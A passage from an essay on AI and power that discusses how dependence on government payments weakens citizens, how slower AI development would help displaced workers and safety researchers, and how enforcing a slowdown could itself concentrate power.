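People who live on government payments depend on whoever controls those payments. In 2018, for example, Venezuela's ruling party set up stands near polling stations where voters could scan the identity card they used to get subsidised food. People whose work the economy no longer needs also cannot strike against a bad government.

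Democracies have some protection against this. In 2016 Alaska's governor, Bill Walker, roughly halved the yearly dividend from the state's oil fund, to $1,022, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. In 2018 voters elected a candidate who had promised a full dividend. Alaskans also had wages, but a similar cut to a basic income would be a disaster for someone with no other income, and if a small group had seized the state, there might be no election to reverse it. Capital accounts that people own are harder to take away than a monthly payment, although they take decades to build up.

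### What slower development would help

Slower AI development would help with several of these problems. If 2.5% of workers in an occupation retire each year, employers can shrink it by a fifth in about nine years without replacing those who retire or dismissing anyone. If AI takes over the same work in two years, employers will dismiss most of the people affected. Even the slower decline hurts young people, because employers hire hardly anyone into an occupation they are shrinking through retirement. Those young people would have time to choose another career, provided AI had not taken over the alternatives as well.

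Safety researchers could use the same years to study each generation of models before it builds the next, and legislators could decide whom a military AI must obey before armies depend on one. Davidson and colleagues cite the risk of a coup as another reason to slow down.

How much workers gain from slowing AI depends on whether development or adoption slows. A pause in training frontier models would not stop employers from adopting existing models, so job losses could continue for years. A tax on automation would protect some jobs, but it would give safety researchers more time only if it also reduced what developers could spend on research.

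Enforcing a slowdown could concentrate power. Narayanan objects that many proposed defences against superintelligence require giving companies and governments more power. An official who can shut down any data centre could choose to shut down only those owned by the president's critics. Anthropic's draft bill would reduce this danger by requiring a judge's order, but a court needs time to issue one, and a fast take-off would leave little time.
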